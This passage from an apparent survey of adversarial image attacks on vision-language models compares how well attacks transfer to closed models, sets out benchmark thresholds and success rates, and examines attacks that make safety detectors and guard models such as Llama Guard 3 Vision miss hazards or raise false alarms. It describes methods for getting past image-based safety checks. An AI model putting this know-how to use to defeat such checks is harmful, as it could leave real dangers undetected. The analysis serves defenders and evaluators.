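| Same starting parts, but the tested model's projector was first trained alone | No transfer |
| Eight close relatives of the tested model attacked together | Close to the maximum, except where the tested model's projector was first trained alone |

The most informative results come from models that began with the same vision encoder, language model and projector. An initial stage of training only the projector was enough to block transfer between them. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that how visual information enters the language model plays a critical part in transfer. They also stress that their failure to find transferable images doesn't prove that none exist.

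Shared components may matter more in other set-ups. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) re-examined an attack designed to work across different prompts. It found that targeted attacks transferred notably better between models with similar vision encoders, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. Results between other models varied drastically.

### Shared perception and private pathways

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why some attacks fail to transfer. Two models can give the same answers to every input while storing information differently. A change to the input then affects both equally, but a change made directly to one model's internal numbers may do nothing in the other.

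Suppose two models hold the same information in a pair of internal numbers, but the second model's pair is rotated by 90 degrees. The first model reads its answer from its first number, and the second model reads its answer from its second. Adding 1 to the first number in both models changes the first model's answer by 1 and the second model's by 0. With more numbers, a change is less likely to transfer by chance. If the second model's representation is a random rotation of the first's, with H numbers in each, the transferred effect averages roughly √(2 / (πH)) of the original size. For H = 768, that is about 3%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction.

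Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a language model like a change to its internal representations, because the image reaches the model through a projector specific to each VLM. They compared how open VLMs represented the same 100 images and found that no two models had similar representations just after the projector. When they optimised the attack signal at that point, skipping the encoder and projector, it transferred between models. An attacker who can only upload images can't do this, but the result suggests that the projector was the obstacle to transfer.

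Similar internal representations also helped attacks transfer between text-only language models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama 3 model in several ways, and the resulting versions had very similar representations (cosine similarity above 0.9). Attacks on these representations transferred well between the versions but mostly failed between independently developed models, whose similarity was below 0.05.

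Misperception attacks often transfer, even though they also have to pass through the target's projector. Taken literally, this theory implies that they shouldn't, so it fits both sets of results only if it is limited to output-steering images.

An attacker doesn't need to know how the target's projector works to make a misperception attack, because each VLM's projector and language model have learned to interpret the output of that VLM's own encoder. If the attack makes the target's encoder produce something like its usual output for a plate, the rest of the model will describe the image as "a china plate", just as it would for a real one.

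An output-steering image only has to contain a signal that makes the chosen answer likely after passing through one particular encoder, projector and language model. It needn't resemble anything the model has learned to recognise, and the same signal needn't have that effect on another model. Output-steering attacks usually exploit how one model turns what it perceives into an answer, unlike misperception attacks, which exploit perception that many models share.

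### How strong the evidence is

Zhang and colleagues give much the same explanation, and their images transferred to closed models. But they tested only misperception attacks, so their results can't show that output-steering attacks would have failed under the same conditions.

The experiments also differed in more than the type of attack. Each of Schaeffer and colleagues' images had to work for many different requests and produce detailed harmful answers, while Zhang and colleagues usually needed one image to produce one mistake. A fairer test would use the same surrogates, pictures, budget and target models for both kinds of attack, and require the same final answer from each.

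In *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026), changing a model's answer was far easier than controlling what it said. Liu and Lao tried to make four small open VLMs include a chosen phrase, such as a web address, in their answers to ordinary questions. Of 6,615 answers, 46.6% changed substantially, but only 50 (0.76%) contained anything related to the phrase, and two contained the phrase itself.

This supports the distinction only indirectly, because every model tested had also served as a surrogate, so the study didn't measure transfer to models that weren't used to make the attack. Liu and Lao report that adding surrogates increased the share of disturbed answers from 50% to 66% and then 75%, but the increase appears to be an artefact of group size. One model, BLIP-2, was never affected, and the others almost always were by this looser measure. With one unaffected model in a group of two, three or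 four, the expected shares are 50%, 67% and 75%.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that output-steering images can transfer between models. It reports images that were made on a single open model and transferred to several others, though less well to closed models. A defender therefore shouldn't treat the projector as a reliable barrier.

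The result may still fit a weaker version of the explanation, because Cui and colleagues attribute the transfer to visual patterns that different models recognise alike. If they are right, these images also exploit shared perception. The explanation would be hard to defend if attack images regularly worked on unrelated models that recognised nothing in common in them. It would also be hard to defend if misperception attacks regularly failed between models whose encoders responded alike to the altered image, unless something later in the target model removed the effect.

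A tester can look for signs of whether an attack changed what the model perceives or how it judges what it perceives by asking it what each altered image shows and whether it is safe. For example, if an image shows a metal bowl entering a microwave, but the model describes a china plate and answers "Safe", the attack probably changed its perception. If the model describes the metal bowl correctly but still answers "Safe", the attack probably changed its judgment, provided that it judged the unaltered image correctly.

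### The prediction for safety detectors

A detector that bases its verdict on what it perceives in an image should be vulnerable to attacks that make it misperceive the image, even if the detector is closed and the attacker has access only to open models. The attacker needs a target picture that the detector would ordinarily classify as safe. For example, if the attack makes the detector perceive a china plate in the robot's gripper, it would answer "Safe", which is correct for the plate but not for the actual scene.

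The rest of a grounded report may not reveal the error. The detector could name the plate, point to the correct place and explain that china can go in a microwave. These parts would all agree, so a consistency check would not catch the error. Someone would have to compare the report with the original scene or with another source, such as a second sensor.

Safety training shouldn't help much either. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model in a misperception attack is still following its instructions, so training it to refuse harmful requests doesn't correct the misperception. The relevant defence is an encoder that is harder to mislead.

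Zhang and colleagues note that even an attacker with complete control over what the model sees can't make it give an answer it would never honestly give. For example, they found that Grok would not say a famous person had died when it could find no other support for the claim. A detector that also receives the microwave's temperature or a list of the objects in the room could therefore resist an attack that would mislead it if it had only the picture.

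Prominent text also made attacks harder. Zhang and colleagues raised the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 for pictures of medicine boxes, probably because VLMs are good at reading the words on them. A large printed warning on a chemical bottle might offer some protection for the same reason, but a plain metal bowl has no text that could counter the attack.

Hiding a hazard from a detector should usually be easier than making it report a particular hazard that isn't there. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with photographs of famous people, it was much easier to stop a model from recognising the person than to make it name a different person chosen by the attacker. To suppress an alarm about a metal bowl, an attacker may need only to stop the detector from recognising the bowl as metal. A detector that treats unfamiliar objects as dangerous would be harder to fool this way, but it would raise more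 false alarms.

Attacks that target the verdict directly may transfer less well. A guard model may have learned its own way of linking images to the label "unsafe", and an image that exploits it need not work on a guard with different training. This fits the low transfer seen between guard models so far. A private detector fine-tuned from a public model may be an exception, because its encoder, projector and language model may all be close to the public versions. That kind of similarity allowed output-steering images to transfer in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments.

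## How often attacks reach current closed models

Misperception attacks developed on open models often work on current closed ones. In August 2026, the strongest of three attacks made five recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe an image the attacker chose in 56% to 81% of attempts. These rates come from an image-description test with a fairly lenient rule for success and fairly large pixel changes, so they are not the share of hazards that a detector would miss.

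### The usual test

Researchers usually use 1,000 pairs of photographs to measure how often attacks reach closed models. Each pair has a source picture, from a 2017 competition on adversarial images, and an unrelated target picture from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The attacker alters the source picture so that open vision encoders represent it much like the target picture. The tester asks the closed model to describe the altered picture and the target picture in one sentence each. A judge model, usually GPT-4o, scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack counts as a success if the score reaches a threshold, now usually 0.5.

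Later studies took this way of judging from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, March 2025), which introduced an attack called M-Attack.

The test can miss damage that would matter to a safety detector. Suppose an altered picture of a metal bowl makes the model describe "a blurry, abstract shape". The test counts the attack as a failure because the attacker wanted a china plate, but a detector that produces such a vague description may also miss the bowl. Li and colleagues examined failed attempts by older attacks and found vague descriptions like this in about 20% of the answers.

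Pairing the pictures at random may also make the attack slightly harder than it would be in practice, where the attacker can choose a target picture that resembles the scene. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* compared the picture pairs used in successful and failed attacks on six closed models. The pairs in successful attacks were only slightly more alike, with an average similarity of 0.475 versus 0.466.

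### What the thresholds mean

The judge's instructions describe each range of scores in words. The table below applies them to a target picture of a child eating cake. The example descriptions are invented, but the success rates are real results against Claude 4.7 for PRAF-Attack, the attack presented in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (May 2026).

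| Threshold | What a score at this level means | Description that might just pass | Success on Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Same general theme, different descriptions | "People at a birthday party" | – |
| 0.5 | Same subject, but details are missing or the perspective differs | "A child at a table" | 76.5% |
| 0.7 | Same subject and same core meaning | "A child having a snack" | 49.6% |
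| 0.8 | Same subject, closely related descriptions | "A child eating dessert" | 30.7% |
| 0.9 | Almost the same meaning | "A young child eating a slice of cake" | 9.5% |

Out of 1,000 altered pictures, 765 count as successes at the standard threshold of 0.5 and 307 at 0.8, with the same attack on the same model. The 458 that pass only the lower threshold made Claude 4.7 describe roughly the intended subject, but not closely enough to pass the stricter one.

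A lower threshold may be better for judging the risk to a detector. If a detector mistakes the metal bowl for "a plate", it will probably answer "Safe", even if it misses the plate's colour and the counter behind it. The 0.5 threshold would count that as a successful attack, but the 0.8 threshold might not. A strict threshold is more relevant when the verdict depends on a detail, such as whether the bowl is glass or metal.

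A lenient threshold could also count coincidences as successes, because two unrelated descriptions sometimes share a theme. Attacks that barely work indicate how often this happens. In the PRAF-Attack comparison, an older method called Chain of Attack had no successes in 6,000 attempts on six closed models at the 0.5 threshold, so successes at 0.5 are very unlikely to be coincidences.

The 0.3 threshold is less reliable than 0.5. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested four weak attacks on 100 pairs. The attacks succeeded on closed models 0% to 1% of the time at the 0.5 threshold, but up to 9% of the time at 0.3.

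### M-Attack's 90% and what became of it

M-Attack had a success rate of 95% on GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and 94% on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Earlier attacks tried to match whole pictures, and the changes they made looked much like random noise. M-Attack instead matched randomly chosen parts of the source picture, and its changes contained recognisable pieces of the target.

Li and colleagues measured those rates on 100 images with the 0.3 threshold. On 1,000 images, the rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% at 0.3, 61.4% at 0.5 and 23.4% at 0.8. They also had people write keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", for each of the original 100 target pictures. GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least one keyword in 82% of cases, about half of them in 54% and all of them in 13%. M-Attack could usually get GPT-4o to mention something from the target picture, but rarely to describe the whole scene.

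The PRAF-Attack comparison reran M-Attack on newer models in 2026. At the 0.8 threshold it succeeded on 22.4% of the pictures with GPT-4o and 2.1% with GPT-5.4. The first figure may look like a collapse from "over 90%", but it is almost the same as the 23.4% that Li and colleagues had found at that threshold a year earlier. The real fall is between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and its size depends on the threshold:

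| Threshold | M-Attack on GPT-4o | M-Attack on GPT-5.4 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 55.4% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 68.1% | 23.0% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 22.4% | 2.1% | 91% |

The top row combines two studies, with GPT-4o results from Li and colleagues and GPT-5.4 results from Yuan and colleagues. The other rows are from the PRAF-Attack comparison.

Some newer models from other companies were easier to attack than earlier versions. At the 0.5 threshold, M-Attack's success rate rose from 5.5% of the pictures with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 44.2% with Claude 4.6 and 52.7% with Claude 4.7. With Gemini, it was 44.4% for version 2.0 and 44.2% for 2.5, then fell to 27.9% for 3.1.

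The oldest figure in each series comes from a different study than the rest, but small differences in set-up are unlikely to explain an eightfold rise. The vision encoder in newer Claude models may respond to pictures more like the public encoders do, though outsiders can't check this. Whatever the cause, upgrading to a newer model doesn't necessarily make a detector harder to fool.

### Newer attacks regain the lost ground

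Three attacks from 2026 did much better than M-Attack on the same models, with refinements of the same basic approach.

PRAF-Attack compares the pictures at intermediate stages of each encoder as well as at the end. FRA-Attack, by Yuan and colleagues, concentrates on fine detail and filters out changes that seem specific to the surrogates. IAU-FOA, from *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment*, matches groups of image patches and favours changes that still work when brightness and colours vary.

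The table gives their results beside M-Attack's. The first three rows are M-Attack's original results. Every rate is for 1,000 pairs with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and the column headings give the threshold.

| Model attacked | Published | M-Attack at 0.5 | M-Attack at 0.8 | Newer attack | Newer attack at 0.5 | Newer attack at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 5.5% | 1.7% | – | – | – |
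| Gemini 2.0 Flash | March 2025 | 44.4% | 15.0% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | March 2025 | 61.4% | 23.4% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2026 | 68.1% | 22.4% | PRAF-Attack | 92.5% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | May 2026 | 44.2% | 7.7% | PRAF-Attack | 81.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | May 2026 | 27.9% | 5.7% | PRAF-Attack | 70.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | May 2026 | 23.0% | 2.1% | PRAF-Attack | 60.8% | 17.7% |
| Claude 4.6 | May 2026 | 44.2% | 9.3% | PRAF-Attack | 69.2% | 25.0% |
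| Claude 4.7 | May 2026 | 52.7% | 13.2% | PRAF-Attack | 76.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | May 2026 | 24.0% | – | FRA-Attack | 46.9% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | May 2026 | 23.4% | – | FRA-Attack | 44.5% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | May 2026 | 26.8% | – | FRA-Attack | 50.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2026 | 42.1% | – | FRA-Attack | 72.9% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2026 | 49.2% | – | FRA-Attack | 76.8% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | October 2026 | 21.9% | – | IAU-FOA | 67.2% | – |
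| GPT-5.5 | October 2026 | 28.5% | – | IAU-FOA | 69.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | October 2026 | 30.9% | – | IAU-FOA | 77.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | October 2026 | 53.5% | – | IAU-FOA | 82.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | October 2026 | – | – | IAU-FOA | 55.7% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | October 2026 | – | – | IAU-FOA | 59.6% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | October 2026 | – | – | IAU-FOA | 61.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | October 2026 | – | – | IAU-FOA | 75.6% | – |
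| Gemini 3.7 Flash | October 2026 | – | – | IAU-FOA | 81.2% | – |

The last five rows show the August 2026 tests, where the average attack success rate was 66.7%. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were somewhat harder to mislead than their predecessors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to mislead than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Using a better attack made a much larger difference. On GPT-5.4, IAU-FOA succeeded three times as often as M-Attack.

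Much of GPT-5.4's apparent resistance to M-Attack came from a weakness in the attack. In a test on 100 pairs, PRAF-Attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 69% of cases, but in only 36% when it didn't use the intermediate stages. On the older open model LLaVA-1.6, using those stages raised the success rate only from 90% to 94%.

The measurements look repeatable. Three studies ran M-Attack on GPT-5.4 and found success rates of 23.0%, 23.4% and 21.9%. Two of the studies share an author, but the other, by Yuan and colleagues, comes from a separate team.

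Comparisons between attacks are less certain because the attacks didn't all use the same surrogates. In the PRAF-Attack paper, switching M-Attack from its usual three surrogates to PRAF-Attack's five raised its success rate on the open model InternVL3-78B from 43.1% to 66.1%. PRAF-Attack reached 86.1%, so a large part of its lead on that model came from the surrogates, though its method also helped.

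According to the IAU-FOA study, M-Attack used the same five surrogates there too. But the study's rate for M-Attack on InternVL3-78B is 44.0%, much closer to the three-surrogate figure than to the five-surrogate one. IAU-FOA's lead over M-Attack may therefore be partly due to the surrogates. A fairer comparison is with MPCAttack, another 2026 attack, which normally uses all five. It averaged 45.2% on the five models from August, compared with 66.7% for IAU-FOA.

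Using a variety of surrogates matters more than any single one of them. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three encoders with one, FRA-Attack's success rate fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 14% on Gemini 3 Flash and 23% on Claude Opus 4.6. Needing several encoders does little to hinder an attacker, since all of them are free to download. PRAF-Attack also needs little computing time, taking less than two minutes per picture on a data-centre graphics card.

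PRAF-Attack worked less well when the target picture contained a lot of small text and the source picture had strong black-and-white patterns. Yuan and colleagues didn't design FRA-Attack for line drawings or pictures with a lot of text, such as screenshots.

### Open and closed models as victims

All three 2026 studies also attacked open models that had not served as surrogates. On average, the attacks worked better on these models than on closed ones, but the ranges overlap in all three studies (only slightly for IAU-FOA). The averages for PRAF-Attack and FRA-Attack are calculated from their results for each model.

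| Attack, at the 0.5 threshold | Six open models: average (range) | Six closed models: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| PRAF-Attack | 87.7% (85.9–90.2%) | 75.1% (60.8–92.5%) |
| FRA-Attack | 66.6% (28.0–87.1%) | 59.9% (44.5–76.8%) |
| IAU-FOA | 86.3% (82.1–91.0%) | 75.0% (67.2–82.2%) |

The gap of 7 to 13 points is smaller than the differences among the closed models. It may also have little to do with openness, because many of the open models in the PRAF-Attack and IAU-FOA tests, such as LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, were older than the closed ones. GPT-4o, the one closed model of a similar age, was easier for PRAF-Attack to mislead than any of the open models.

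Some of the open models were also related to the surrogates. PRAF-Attack and IAU-FOA both used a small InternVL3 model as a surrogate and then attacked larger InternVL models. With that surrogate and one other, M-Attack's rate rose by 23 points on InternVL3-78B but by only 7 to 12 on the other five open models. The larger rise seems to be because InternVL3-78B is in the same family as the surrogate. But the rise was smallest on InternVL3.5-14B, a newer model in that family, so being related to a surrogate doesn't always make a model much easier to attack.

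Yuan and colleagues tested newer open models, and most were still easy to mislead. FRA-Attack's success rate was 80.6% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 87.1% on GLM-4.6V and 69.0% on Kimi-K2.5. The exception was Google's Gemma 3 27B, at 28.0%, which is lower than the rate for any closed model in the study.

Even that 28.0% may be too high. The four weak attacks that almost never worked on other models counted as successful on Gemma 9% to 16% of the time at the 0.5 threshold, and 54% to 68% of the time at 0.3. The judge evidently rated Gemma's descriptions of unrelated pictures as similar fairly often, perhaps because the descriptions were vague. A tester can check for this by scoring the unaltered source pictures against the target pictures. If 10% of those pairs pass, some of the apparent successes are probably coincidences.

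These results give someone choosing a detector little reason to expect a closed model to resist such attacks. The comparison leaves out direct attacks that use full access to a model's weights, a risk that mainly affects open models.

### Reasoning modes

Many closed models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In the tests so far, longer reasoning made almost no difference to whether a model noticed that something was wrong with the picture.

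Yuan and colleagues ran four attacks on three closed models with reasoning off and on, using the same 1,000 pairs and the 0.5 threshold:

| Attack | GPT-5.4, off → on | Claude Opus 4.6, off → on | Gemini 3 Flash, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23.4% → 23.0% | 49.2% → 45.6% | 26.8% → 26.8% |
| FOA-Attack | 27.3% → 27.7% | 51.3% → 51.1% | 30.9% → 34.7% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9% → 38.8% | 64.5% → 66.7% | 47.5% → 45.4% |
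| FRA-Attack | 44.5% → 46.1% | 76.8% → 74.0% | 50.8% → 51.0% |

Reasoning raised the success rate in six of the twelve comparisons, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one. The average change was zero, and the largest was 3.8 points.

Li and colleagues found similar results in 2025, using 100 images and the 0.3 threshold. M-Attack's success rate was 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 35% on its reasoning version. It was 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81% on its reasoning version.

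Both teams give a similar explanation. The model reasons in text, after the vision encoder has processed the picture, and the two versions of a model probably share the same encoder. If the encoder's output represents the picture as a china plate, the model can only reason from that representation.

That fits the results, but the test gave the models very little to reason about. They had to describe a picture in a sentence, with no second source of information and no hint that the picture might be wrong. A hazard detector could have more information. If an earlier frame showed a metal bowl in the gripper and the next one seems to show a plate, a model that reasons about the sequence might detect the contradiction. Tests with video or several sensors would be needed to find out whether reasoning protects a detector in this way.

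### The size of the change and of the sample

All the rates in the main table use a budget of 16/255, twice what Zhang and colleagues mostly used in their attacks on closed models. The budget makes a large difference. Yuan and colleagues tried FRA-Attack at four budgets on 100 pairs and averaged the results over GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash:

| Budget | Average success at the 0.5 threshold |
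|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

Halving the standard perturbation budget more than halves the success rate, and halving it again nearly stops the attack. In 2025, M-Attack's success rate also fell with a smaller budget, but the size of the drop varied a lot between models. At the 0.3 threshold, reducing the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered the rate from 95% to 82% on GPT-4o and from 29% to 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

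The perturbation budget matters more to a defender when people review the images, because they might notice larger changes. If nobody looks at the images, as with many robot cameras, an attacker who can alter the image file has no reason to stay within 8/255 or even 16/255.

Some published comparisons don't hold every attack to the same limit on pixel changes. The IAU-FOA study did not hold AdvDiffVLM, an older attack, to the 16/255 limit, and it succeeded on 27.7% of pictures against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yuan and colleagues report the same limit for every attack they tested, and in their tests AdvDiffVLM succeeded on 1% of pictures against the same model. The limit is probably the main reason for the difference.

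Small samples have also made attacks look stronger than they are. Several of the studies used 100 pairs for their side experiments, and the rates on those pairs were higher than on the full 1,000:

| Attack and model | Threshold | On 100 pairs | On 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack on GPT-4o | 0.3 | 95% | 86.8% |
| PRAF-Attack on GPT-5.4 | 0.5 | 69% | 60.8% |
| IAU-FOA on GPT-5.4 | 0.5 | 81% | 67.2% |

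If the true rate is about 67%, a random sample of 100 pairs would usually give a result within 9 points of it. The gap for IAU-FOA is 14 points, so its 100 pairs were probably easier than average. When a tester can test only 100 pairs, drawing them at random and using the same ones for every model keeps the comparison between models fair, even if the rates themselves are too high or too low.

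## Attacks that change a safety verdict

Altered images can change safety verdicts as well as captions, even in recent closed models. The strongest evidence is for harmful pictures, such as violent ones. The evidence on physical dangers is a few hand-picked examples.

### From a wrong caption to a wrong verdict

A wrong caption doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. If an attack makes a detector mistake the metal bowl for a metal pan, the detector will still answer "Unsafe". An attack can also hide the hazard without producing the caption the attacker wanted. The 56% to 81% success rates from the August 2026 caption tests could therefore be higher or lower than the rate at which the same attacks would change a hazard detector's verdict. Yuan and colleagues list their reliance on captions as a limitation of their attack study.

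An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the detector's miss rate on unaltered pictures. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 hazards in unaltered pictures and only 20 of the 100 after an attack. Counting every missed hazard as a success gives a rate of 80%, but the detector had already missed 20 hazards before the attack. The attack hid at least 60 (75%) of the 80 hazards that the detector had caught.

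Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, showed that images altered using public encoders can disrupt more than captioning. They first asked six recent models ordinary questions about photographs. The models' average accuracy fell from 60.7% on the unaltered photographs to 16.1% on the altered ones.

They then asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether unsafe pictures from UnsafeBench contained a particular kind of harmful content. The detection rates below are averages over four categories: illegal activity, violence, sexual content and shocking content. The last column is calculated from these rates.

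| Model | Detected, unaltered | Detected, altered | Share of detections lost (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 9.1% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.7% | 1.0% | 98% |

On GPT-5.5, the same attack succeeded in the caption test 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort, so it seems to have changed verdicts more often than it produced the intended caption. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different pictures. But the result is plausible, because an attacker can change the verdict just by stopping the model from detecting the harm.

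The models also gave plausible reasons for their wrong verdicts. They described violent pictures as people walking near a wall or as a decorated kitchen. Someone who read only a model's report would have had no reason to doubt the verdict.

These are the closest results so far to a test of closed safety detectors. However, the task was to recognise harmful content rather than a developing accident, and Nie and colleagues didn't score whether the models pointed to the right part of the picture. Their standard budget was the usual 16/255.

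*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) and other audits of commercial moderation services have also found that altering a harmful picture can change the verdict on it.

### Dangerous things judged safe

Most of the evidence on physical danger comes from the May 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich. In one case, they altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, so that public encoders represented it much like a picture of a supplement for pregnant women. They then asked six production models whether the product was safe to take during pregnancy.

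The open Llama 4 Maverick called it safe in all five trials, as did Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Roaccutane and gave the correct warning.

Five wrong answers out of five suggest that a model will usually get this picture wrong. A model that erred only 55% of the time would give five wrong answers in a row about one time in 20. But all 25 wrong answers were about one altered picture, so they are weak evidence of how often the attack would work on other medicines, let alone on kitchen or laboratory hazards.

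The study gives other examples, each also based on a single picture. Grok confirmed that a death cap, one of the world's most poisonous mushrooms, was safe to eat after the researchers altered the picture to resemble an edible oyster mushroom. It also recommended cooking a pufferfish at home and supplied a recipe.

The attack can also cause false alarms. When the researchers altered a picture of the painkiller Tylenol to resemble Roaccutane, Grok 4.2 warned of severe harm to the baby. When asked an open-ended question, it also named Roaccutane, which could have alerted a user looking at a box of Tylenol. When asked for a single sentence, Grok gave the same wrong verdict without naming Roaccutane. An operator should therefore make a detector name the object it is judging, even if that makes the report longer.

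Small changes can reverse a model's judgment. At a budget of 4/255, the researchers almost never got a model to name a famous person of their choice. But in a shopping example with the same budget, most of the six models stopped recommending an Apple Watch and chose a cheaper rival. This is only one example, but it suggests that changing a judgment can be easier than controlling a description.

### Historical photographs judged fake

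Zhang and colleagues also tested eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the Moon landing and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. They altered each one to match the words "fake news" and asked each model five times whether the photograph was authentic. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Answers calling the photograph fake, out of 40 | Share |
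|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 40 | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 39 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27 | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 19 | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 37.5% |

Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights are public, resisted being misled as well as the closed GPT-5.4 did, and better than Grok 4.2 and a Gemini image generator. The image generator is a different model from the Gemini 3.1 Pro that recognised Roaccutane, so the two Gemini results don't contradict each other.

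The paper states that all the models except Claude were fooled in most cases, but Qwen was fooled in 47.5%. Qwen and Claude also differ by only four answers.

A bigger problem is that a model might call an altered photograph fake because it noticed the alteration, without misperceiving the event. This is plausible because, in another test, models shown an original picture beside its altered version correctly identified the altered one from its visible noise. The study gives no results for the unaltered historical photographs or for the same photographs with random noise, so it's unclear how many of the "fake" answers came from the intended misperception. The medicine case doesn't have this problem, because noticing noise wouldn't make a model call a dangerous drug safe.

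The researchers also selected suitable source and target pictures by hand, so these percentages don't estimate what would happen with a random sample of hazards. They argue that a determined attacker could do better by trying several versions first, which may be true of someone with time to prepare.

Text in the picture also made the attack harder, so the medicine pictures needed the larger perturbation budget of 32/255. In a test with news articles, the attack failed when the question directed the model to the article's text. This suggests that an operator could make a detector harder to fool by having it read any visible labels before giving a verdict.

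### Meta's test of Llama Guard 3 Vision

An attacker with a model's weights doesn't have to rely on transfer. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of direct attack on Meta's own guard, which can check either a user's request (a picture and text) or an assistant's written reply. The researchers altered the pictures in 100 harmful conversations to make the guard answer "safe".

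| Perturbation budget | Harmful requests judged safe | Harmful replies judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
| 255/255 | 82% | 27% |

When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the share of harmful requests the guard flagged fell from 79% to 30%. Much larger changes lowered it only a little further. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the picture completely, but the guard still flagged 18% of the harmful requests, probably because the text was enough to identify them.

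The guard was harder to fool when it checked replies than when it checked requests. Chi and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on the text of the reply, which an altered picture can't change. A hazard detector that monitors a camera feed usually has no such text, so the results for requests are a better guide to its vulnerability. Even those results may understate it, because requests include some text.

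The researchers describe their results as an upper bound on the guard's vulnerability in practice, partly because their attacker knew what the assistant would reply. For requests, full access is quite a realistic assumption if an operator uses the public model unchanged, but less realistic if the operator has trained the model further and kept the new weights private. The study didn't test whether the altered pictures also worked on other models.

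A model's accuracy on ordinary pictures poorly predicts how well it will withstand such an attack. Fox and colleagues attacked two open models, with full access to both. Llama 3.2 Vision, from the family on which Meta built this guard, started with a lower score than LLaVA-1.5 but lost less accuracy.

### False alarms in open guard models

Chi and colleagues considered only attacks that hide harm. They wrote that making the guard flag safe conversations "does not seem to be a useful goal". Shi and colleagues disagree, and describe a scenario in which a competitor posts altered but harmless-looking pictures online, other people use them in ordinary requests, and the guard blocks those requests.

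This attacker doesn't know what text people will send with the pictures, so the study tested several kinds. Some were the prompts used to make the attack. Ten were general questions, such as "What does this image depict?" For the most realistic test, GPT-4o-mini wrote ten requests for each picture. For a photograph of a teal van, the requests included painting the van red and guessing the country from its number plate. The researchers replaced any prompt that triggered an alarm on the unaltered picture, which kept the false alarm rate before the attack close to zero.

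These are the shares of altered pictures that Llama Guard 3 Vision wrongly flagged at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Both the older and the new attack push the guard's answer towards "unsafe". The new one also makes the guard's encoder represent the picture more like a collection of unsafe pictures.

| Text sent with the picture | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts used to make the attack | 96.5% | 98.9% |
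| General questions | 62.1% | 77.6% |
| Realistic requests | 68.7% | 82.8% |

Both attacks look almost perfect when tested only on the prompts the attacker prepared for. With realistic requests, the older attack's success rate falls by 28 percentage points and the new one's by 16. Testers should therefore use prompts that played no part in making the pictures.

The study attacked four open guards: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LlavaGuard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. With realistic requests, the new attack caused false alarms 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the guard it was made for. On the other three guards, the same pictures caused false alarms only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time.

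Full access also makes small changes more effective. On the same set of photographs, halving the budget to 8/255 lowered the success rates on the attacked guards only slightly, to between 70.4% and 80.6%. In the transfer tests by Yuan and colleagues, halving the budget cut the success rate by more than half.

The attacker could also choose the type of false alarm. In one test, Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled 80.6% of the altered harmless pictures as violent crimes. On a site that suspends users for serious violations, such a label could do more harm than a blocked request.

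Simple image processing helped only a little. The researchers processed the pictures made for Llama Guard 3 Vision at 8/255 before the guard saw them:

| Processing | False alarms on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| JPEG compression | 71.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 67.0% |
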